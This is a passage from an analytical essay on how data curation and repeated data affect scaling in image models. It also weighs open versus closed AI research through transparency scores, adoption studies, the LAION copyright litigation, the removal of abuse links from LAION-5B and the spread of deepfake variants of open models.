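But DatologyAI used late fusion. It started from a finished language model, Qwen3, and it uses "pretraining" to mean only the stage that joins this model to an image encoder. By the 6ND rule, the stage takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Training a 2-billion-parameter language model on only 1 trillion text tokens would take 40 times as much. If the published ratios cover only the joining stage, adding the cost of such a language model to both sides gives

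(17 + 40)/(1 + 40) ≈ 1.4

(87 + 40)/(1 + 40) ≈ 3.1

The savings are large for a developer who already has a good language model, but small if the developer has to train one. The training compute figures also exclude the work of running the filters and generating the synthetic examples. DatologyAI sells curation, and outsiders would need the curated data to check how much each step contributed.

### What a lower curve is worth

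If curation lowers the curve without changing its slope, the scaling law gives the value of the shift. When curation multiplies the data term by s at every scale, the same result without curation requires k times as much data, where

1/k^β = s, so k = s^(−1/β)

At β = 1/3, a 20% cut gives k = 0.8⁻³ ≈ 1.95, so it is worth about twice the data.

| Cut in the data term | Equivalent data at β = 1/3 | Equivalent data at β = 1/2 |
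|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 20% | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 8 times | 4 times |

In the invented model used earlier, a 20% cut at 10 billion tokens lowers the total loss from 2.40 to 2.32. Achieving the same small drop without curation would take nearly 10 billion more tokens.

However, lowering the curve has the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor. At the growth rates in the previous section, the number of images a large run needs roughly doubles each year, so a method equivalent to doubling the data postpones a shortage by about a year. A developer would need a new improvement of the same size every year to keep pace.

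A steeper curve would be worth more and more. If curation raises the exponent from β to β′ and the two curves meet at D₀ tokens, then at D tokens each curated token is worth

(D/D₀)^(β′/β − 1)

ordinary ones. With β = 1/3 and β′ = 1/2, a curated token is worth 10 ordinary tokens once the data have grown 100-fold, and 100 once they have grown 10,000-fold. Developers would have strong reasons to invest in curation before buying more compute.

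### Evidence for a steeper curve

The idea that selecting data could change the slope goes back to *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022). Suppose a model is learning to separate two classes. Most new examples drawn at random lie far from the boundary, where the model is already right, so it learns less from each one than from the one before. This diminishing return produces a power law. A developer who could pick out only the informative examples would keep the gain per example high.

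For the perceptron, a very simple network, the team calculated that choosing examples with a good enough score could make the error fall almost exponentially, with every fixed number of additional examples cutting it by the same proportion. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the theory, adds that the team also beat the power law in practice with larger networks on ImageNet.

The calculation counts only the examples that remain after selection, but a team also has to collect the ones it discards. A team that wants 1 billion examples and keeps 10% has to start with 10 billion. This kind of selection saves compute, but it can use up the supply of images faster.

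A good score for ranking examples is also hard to find. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning methods that use such scores generally can't beat the power law when they keep 30% or less of the data, and that most do worse than random selection in that range. The remaining examples no longer resemble the data people will use the model on. Web-scale filters usually keep much less than 30%, but they mainly remove bad pairs, while pruning methods choose among good examples.

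Goyal and colleagues measured slopes for web data directly. They ranked the 128 million pairs in a DataComp pool by T-MARS score, made four sets of 12.8 million pairs from the top 40%, and trained CLIP models on each. They fitted the error with

error = a·n^b + d

where n is the number of samples the model trains on, and b is negative. The magnitude of b ranged from 0.18 for the best set to 0.10 for the worst, and was 0.14 for web data as a whole. By these figures, halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 47 times as many samples of the best data, 140 times as many of average data and 1,000 times as many of the worst.

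This is the most direct evidence that better data steepen the curve, but it depends on how Goyal and colleagues fitted the curves. They gave every set the same a, so most of the difference in quality had to appear in b. Each model also trained for only 2 to 10 passes, and over that fivefold range of n, a lower curve and a steeper one look similar. However, the fitted values correctly predicted the results of training on combinations of the sets, which the fit had not used.

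Nezhurina and colleagues covered a much wider range. They trained CLIP and MaMMUT (a related model that also learns to write captions) in 15 configurations on up to 3 billion samples. They also compared three open datasets of 1.4 billion image-text pairs each. Re-LAION is a cleaned version of LAION-2B, DataComp-1.4B is the filtered DataComp set, and DFN-1.4B comes from the data filtering network.

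The models improved faster with compute at classifying ImageNet photographs when trained on DataComp than when trained on Re-LAION. The two datasets gave similar curves for matching pictures with captions, with Re-LAION slightly better, so the filtering steepened the curve only for classification. Models trained on OpenAI's private data also scaled better on classification than those trained on LAION data, but worse on matching.

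DFN gave the best results on both tasks, but the team measured it only up to 300 million samples, so no model trained on the same pair twice. Nezhurina and colleagues note that the builders of DFN had also trained their filter on ImageNet and MS-COCO, the source of the matching test. The filter may therefore have favoured pairs that resemble the test data.

In that study, "faster" means that error falls more quickly at a given amount of compute, not that the fitted exponent is higher. The exponent is hard to separate from the error floor, because subtracting a higher floor makes the remaining error appear to fall more steeply. For MaMMUT on ImageNet, one training schedule gave an exponent of 0.23 with a floor of 8% error, and another gave 0.38 with a floor of 20%. The team therefore warns against ranking models by exponent.

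Farina and colleagues' gains widen over a 32-fold range of training tokens, as a steeper curve would predict. But a constant advantage can also look like a growing one as models approach 60% accuracy, because equal steps of underlying improvement add more percentage points there than near the extremes, as the earlier conversion showed.

There is therefore much stronger evidence that curation lowers the curve than that it steepens it. Steepening is credible on tasks close to what the filter or mixture favours, as long as the data are fresh. All of these slope measurements come from models that match or read images. None of these teams trained a family of image generators on both raw and curated data, which would be needed to measure the effect on the slope for image generation.

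### Why a strict filter can lose at large compute

Filtering raises the average quality of image-text pairs but leaves fewer of them, so a long training run has to repeat each one more often. Goyal and colleagues tested this with a LAION-style filter that kept about 10% of 128 million pairs. After 128 million training samples, accuracy averaged over 18 tasks was 7.5 points higher with the filtered data. Beyond about 450 million samples, the unfiltered data gave better results. By then, training had used each pair about 35 times in the filtered set and 3.5 times in the unfiltered set.

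To describe this, they let the exponent shrink with each pass:

b_(k+1) = b·(1/2)^(k/τ)

Here k is the number of earlier passes, and τ is the number of passes it takes to halve the exponent. If τ is 4 and b starts at 0.18, as for the best set, the magnitude of the exponent is 0.18, 0.15, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.09 in the first five passes. By the fifth, a repeated good pair is less useful than a new poor pair, whose exponent has a magnitude of 0.10. In the actual fits, the best set also fell below the worst one after the fourth pass.

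A strict filter can do worse than a looser one at scale even if it never changes the slope. From a pool of 10 billion pairs, for example, a strict filter might keep the best 1 billion, each worth 4 average pairs, while a looser one keeps the best 4 billion, each worth 2 on average. The table gives the value of each choice in billions of fresh average pairs, assuming repeated passes lose value as Khandelwal and colleagues estimated for images.

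| Training samples | Strict filter | Looser filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 billion | 6.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 billion | 7.8 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 billion | 8.0 | 13.1 | 8.0 |
| 16 billion | 8.0 | 15.6 | 14.5 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 16.0 | 18.9 |

The strict filter is best for small runs, the looser one for medium runs, and the whole pool for the largest. Goyal and colleagues' fitted curves for ImageNet show the same order. The top tenth of the pool performed best up to about 100 million training samples, the top fifth from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

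DataComp's rules hide this effect. Gadre and colleagues found that the ranking of filters was largely the same in pools of different sizes, but DataComp's training budget grows with the pool, so a filter that keeps 10% of the data leads to ten passes over what remains at every pool size. Developers usually have more compute over time but no larger pool.

Repeating training data also hurts larger models. Nezhurina and colleagues predicted that a MaMMUT model trained on 12.8 billion distinct samples would reach 82% accuracy on ImageNet. They had only the 1.4 billion pairs of DataComp, so they trained the model on each pair about nine times, and it reached 80.3%. They attribute the gap to repetition.

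Goyal and colleagues expect the crossover to come later in larger pools, at least for CLIP. CLIP learns by distinguishing each picture's caption from those of other pictures, so a pool with ten times as many pairs contains a hundred times as many comparisons. Repetition may also harm diffusion models less, as the Abra results suggested.

How strictly to filter data for an image generator therefore depends on the size of the training run. By the previous section's estimate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOPs calls for about 5.6 billion images. With a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, the run would make about 3 passes over the filtered data if the filter keeps 15%, like DFN, more than 4 if it keeps 10%, like LAION's, and about 15 if it keeps 3%, like MONET's.

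## Whether continued progress needs open research

A large company can work out privately how strictly to filter its images, how often to repeat them and how to split its compute, but outsiders can do so only if somebody publishes enough to work with. Whether progress needs open research depends on whether "progress" means better models at the frontier or a wider public understanding of why models get better. Several cases show directly that open research improves public understanding, but the evidence that frontier models depend on it to improve is mostly circumstantial.

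### What a developer can open

Developers and funders can open five things, and each one lets outsiders do something different.

| What is open | What outsiders can do | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, adapt it and study its internal activity | Trace its behaviour to its training examples |
| Training data | Count concepts, look for test questions, train other models on the same examples | Reproduce the original model |
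| Recipe | Repeat the training procedure on other data | Tell how much the original data contributed |
| Findings | Use a fitted formula and criticise the method | Rerun the experiment |
| Access to compute | Run new experiments | Compare them with models whose training is secret |

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open software, covers 16 notable open releases, none of which includes the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative requires for a model to count as open source. A few public and non-profit developers go further. A Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of its national model, and Ai2 also publishes intermediate checkpoints and evaluations.

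### The argument and its test cases

The first argument for open research is that controlled experiments require known data. Without public datasets, Udandarao and colleagues could not have counted concepts, and Nezhurina and colleagues could not have compared how models improve on different data. Public data was also necessary for a project that Ai2 describes, in which outside researchers used the training data of its Olmo models to check whether the models' stated knowledge cutoffs (the dates after which they should have no information) match the information they rely on.

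A few disclosed numbers can sometimes show how far companies' practice differs from published research. In an August 2025 analysis in its collection *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. Recent language models had trained on about 20 times more data per parameter than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of about 20 tokens, or roughly 400 tokens per parameter. Developers may accept the extra training cost because a smaller model is cheaper to run, the same trade-off that Chickering and colleagues studied for image generators.

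Outsiders can correct only published research. The Luma AI and Adobe Research teams could correct the older rule for splitting compute in image generators because Liang and colleagues had published their exponents and training settings. The correction also required new experiments, but not model weights, and it took about two years. If a company had made the same error in a private rule, it might have found the error sooner or never, and outsiders would not know.

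Finally, more groups can try more designs. If each design has a 2% chance of being a real improvement, one group that tests 10 designs has an 18% chance of finding at least one. Ten groups that test 10 each have an 87% chance together, assuming they try different designs. Publication lets groups avoid repeating each other's failures and lets everyone use a success.

Companies and universities build on each other's releases. Luma AI trained the Abra models on images from DataComp-1B, a dataset published by other researchers. Khandelwal and colleagues, who work at universities, used Mistral's text tokeniser, the image tokeniser from Emu3.5 and a data mixture modelled on published recipes, including Meta's Chameleon for images. They write that the training details of frontier systems remain "behind closed doors as trade secrets", and they aimed partly to work out publicly what the companies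 that build those systems presumably already know.

### Open data without compute

Khandelwal and colleagues used openly licensed data, so anyone could in principle repeat their study, but it took about 300,000 hours on Nvidia GH200 chips, or 49 days on 256 of them. The 268 runs averaged about 1,100 chip-hours each. The team ran them on Alps, a public supercomputer in Switzerland. A university group with the same data and no such allocation could have trained a few of the models, but it could not have fitted a law with separate terms for model size, data, repetition and interference.

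Even with this budget, the training runs were far smaller than a frontier model's. The table compares the training compute of the largest test model, calculated at 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token, with that of the largest Abra model and with Epoch AI's estimates for commercial language models.

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and colleagues' test model | Research model | 5 × 10²¹ |
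| Largest Abra model | Research model | 10²² |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | Open | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | Closed | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | Closed | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI marks its entries for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. If they are roughly right, GPT-5 took about 14,000 times as much compute as the largest model on which Khandelwal and colleagues tested their scaling law. Public research can establish the form of a scaling law and measure its constants at small scale, but outsiders have to extrapolate over four orders of magnitude to reach the largest systems. Larger compute allocations on public machines would narrow this gap, as would disclosure of loss curves by the companies that have already trained such models, but opening more datasets would not.

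### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI developers on 100 indicators of how openly they describe the building, testing and use of their main model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), reports an average of 40 out of 100 for 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023.

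Training data and training compute are among the topics companies disclose least about. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, including its size and architecture. Without knowing model size, data and compute, outsiders can't place these companies' models on any scaling curve. Midjourney, which makes image generators, tied with xAI for the lowest score, 14. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports, so outsiders also can't tell how much of a high test score comes from memorised questions.

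The drop in the average score from 58 to 40 overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. For the 2025 edition, the team rewrote the indicators for the first time and made several stricter. It also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for about half of the drop.

Some of the decline in transparency is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's fell by 37 points, although changes in the indicators could explain part of both drops.

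IBM scored 95 on the index, the highest score in any edition, so at least one large company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. But IBM does not compete to build the most capable model, and the most transparent companies mainly sell to other businesses, which may ask for such information. Developers of open-weight models score higher on average, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three of the most influential, averaged only 30.

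Lawsuits are another reason for secrecy. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, published by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports that developers commonly cite the threat of litigation as a reason for sharing less about their data. Public-interest groups do this as well as companies, so researchers lose information even from the developers most inclined to provide it.

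### What researchers do with open models

If openness speeds up research, its effects should show in the scientific literature. In the MIT study *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined about half a million papers that cite foundation models (large pretrained models that others can adapt). They used a language model to classify, from the text around each citation, whether the researchers had used the cited model, customised it or only mentioned it.

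Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted had open weights. Scientists customised open models in 40% of adoptions and closed models in 18%. Vision models made up 62% of all use, so openness probably matters at least as much for research with images as for research with text. But from 2020 through 2023, use of closed models grew 423% a year from a much smaller base, compared with 24% for open ones.

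The customisation figures do not show that open weights caused more research. A biologist who plans to retrain a model on microscope images has to choose one that allows retraining, and might have trained a smaller model from scratch if no open one had existed. The study also found that scientists mostly use old, small models. By 2024, the average newly built model was 6.9 times larger than the average one adopted in science. Free weights apparently don't remove the cost of running a large model.

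In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 whose authors had used a language model between January 2023 and June 2026. Among papers that used only one family of models, the share using open-weight models reached 44% in 2026, while the share using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 81% in 2023 to 44%. Dunivin's open-weight share is lower than the one Trišović and colleagues found, mainly because Dunivin counted only language models and so left out the older open vision networks that many scientists use.

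Much of the recent growth in the use of open-weight models came from Chinese models, above all Alibaba's Qwen. Use of Llama and Mistral, the main Western open families, fell from 2025 to 2026. Among papers that used a single model family, about 52% of those from Chinese institutions used an open-weight model in 2026, compared with about 28% of those with no observed link to China, after adjustment for field and date. Dunivin concludes that the rise is "not a general turn toward open science". Researchers may choose Qwen because it is good, cheap, available and strong in Chinese, and few Qwen users could inspect its training data.

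Both studies measure use. Estimating what openness adds to research output would require comparing similar fields before and after an important model or dataset is released or withdrawn.

### The case for closed development

The most capable models come from companies that keep their weights, data and training methods secret. Epoch AI measures the lag of open-weight models as the time since the best closed model reached the same score.

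| Ability | Lag of open-weight models | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | About 3 months | October 2025 |
| Overall | About 4 months | May 2026 |
| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

The UK's AI safety institute estimated a similar lag of four to seven months for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" and warns against treating the gap as a single number, because one number hides which abilities are behind. In the table, for example, the lag in reasoning about photographs is nearly twice the overall lag.

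For image generation, the best public comparison is Arena (2026), a site that ranks models by visitors' votes. In January 2026, its seven highest-rated image generators were all proprietary. The first model with a community licence, from Tencent, was eighth with 1,150 points against 1,238 for the leader from OpenAI. On the usual scale for such ratings, an 88-point difference means that voters would prefer the leader in about

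1/(1 + 10^(−88/400)) ≈ 62%

of direct comparisons. Tencent's model was also within 4 points of the fifth-ranked one, which is about the size of the measurement error. A small group of companies was well ahead, and the open model was level with the next tier.

Companies also need a return on what they spend. If a company publishes the weights of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, other firms can sell access to it without paying to develop it. Prices already reflect such competition. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, estimates that the median leading open-weight model costs about 15% less to use than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% less. If every developer had to publish everything, fewer investors might fund the largest training runs, which produce the models that open developers follow. This is a serious argument for keeping weights private but a weaker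 one for keeping findings private, since a rival that learns that image generators need about 200 tokens per parameter still has to pay for the training.

OpenAI's scaling study in 2020 and DeepMind's in 2022 shaped nearly all later work on scaling, but neither company released the weights of its best models at the time. Frontier companies could therefore publish important findings and remain at the frontier. They also benefit from other groups' openness, because their staff can read public papers and download public datasets, while outsiders can't read the companies' internal reports. A closed laboratory's lead therefore doesn't show that it could have made the same progress without open research.

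Closed models can also help open ones. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.5 a capability score of 148.2 and GPT-5 a score of 150.0, a difference well within the uncertainty of both. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 almost six months after OpenAI released GPT-5 and, by Epoch AI's estimates, used about a tenth of the compute. Better methods, better hardware and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, may all explain the lower compute use. If distillation accounts for much of it, open models stay close to the leading closed models partly by training on their outputs.

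No one has measured how much more slowly the most capable models would improve without public research. Companies that stopped reading public papers would clearly lose something, but their many researchers could rediscover a good deal of it. Public understanding does depend on open research, because secret findings don't add to it.

### Moves towards and away from openness

Since 2025, companies have moved both toward and away from open releases. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, a multimodal model with 975 billion parameters, under a permissive licence. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same month. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

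Meta, once the leading Western advocate of open weights, moved away from them. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, as available only through a paid interface, although Tunguz counts it among the open releases. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but only sells access to others, including Qwen 3.6 Plus. A company that withholds its strongest models still gains users and outside improvements from the ones it releases, so researchers can't assume that an open family's strongest models will continue to be open.

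### Copyright claims against LAION

Publishing data carries legal risks. The leading European case concerns a photograph by Robert Kneschke, which LAION downloaded in 2021 while building its dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. LAION used software to check whether the picture matched its description, then published a link to it and the description, but not the picture itself. Kneschke sued to stop LAION from using his work.

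A Hamburg court dismissed the claim in September 2024, and the city's higher court dismissed the appeal on 10 December 2025, as Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces the federal court's account of the reasoning. The appeal judges held that LAION had copied the photograph, but that two exceptions in German copyright law allowed it:

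- Anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns) unless the rights holder has opted out in machine-readable form. The agency that displayed the picture had banned automated programs in ordinary prose, and Kneschke had not shown that software could read such a ban in 2021.
- Non-commercial research organisations may copy works for scientific text and data mining. LAION qualified, even though commercial companies can also use its dataset.

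The second exception protects LAION's kind of openness, since an open dataset is by definition available to companies. The first exception may protect later datasets less, because language models can now read a ban written in ordinary prose.

The Federal Court of Justice scheduled its hearing of Kneschke's further appeal for 3 September 2026 and will announce its decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The Hamburg judgment concerns only making a dataset, and the judges left open whether the exceptions also cover training image generators.

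Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the EU's highest court, wrote on 3 November 2026 that the exception for text and data mining usually covers training on protected works, provided that developers don't collect them from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. He was advising the court on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over its Gemini model. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) notes that his opinion doesn't bind the court, although the judges often follow such advice.

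Szpunar also thought the questions about training were inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Anyone can search LAION's published links for a photograph, but a publisher can't search a private dataset. A developer who opens its data therefore risks claims that a secretive one may avoid, which gives even well-meaning developers a reason to disclose less.

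### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained more than 3,000 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset, compared its data with lists from child-protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, and removed 2,236 links. It released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Researchers, including Nezhurina and colleagues, have since used the cleaned data.

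LAION removed about one link in 2.6 million, but even a few such images gravely harm the children in them, and a model trained on them may become better at producing more. Publishing the dataset made this worse in one respect, because it gave anyone a list of the addresses, and LAION can't recall copies people already downloaded.

Supporters of openness reply that Thiel could find the images only because the dataset was public. Companies that collect pictures from the same web face the same problem, and outsiders can't check whether they have solved it. This is a good argument for outside inspection, but inspection doesn't require making the data public. LAION could have had child-protection organisations screen the links before the first release, as it did before the second, and private developers could give the same organisations access to their data without publishing it.

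### Sexual deepfakes

A company that keeps its image generator on its own servers can block prompts, check pictures before showing them and ban users. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights, because users can remove the safeguards or train the model further. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of openly released image generators adapted to depict particular people. The variants had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total. About 96% depicted women, and many had descriptions suggesting they were meant for making sexual images. Someone can make a variant from as few as 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes on a consumer-grade chip.

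Closed systems also cause this harm when their owners set weak limits. In January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X after people used Grok, whose image generator is closed, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. However, the owner of a closed system can tighten its rules the next day. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers images made with any model, but it applies only after someone has published them.

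This risk comes from open weights, whereas the scaling studies relied mainly on open data, recipes and findings. A group could publish every loss curve and training setting from a family of image generators, along with the smaller models, and withhold only the weights of the model best at making realistic pictures of people.
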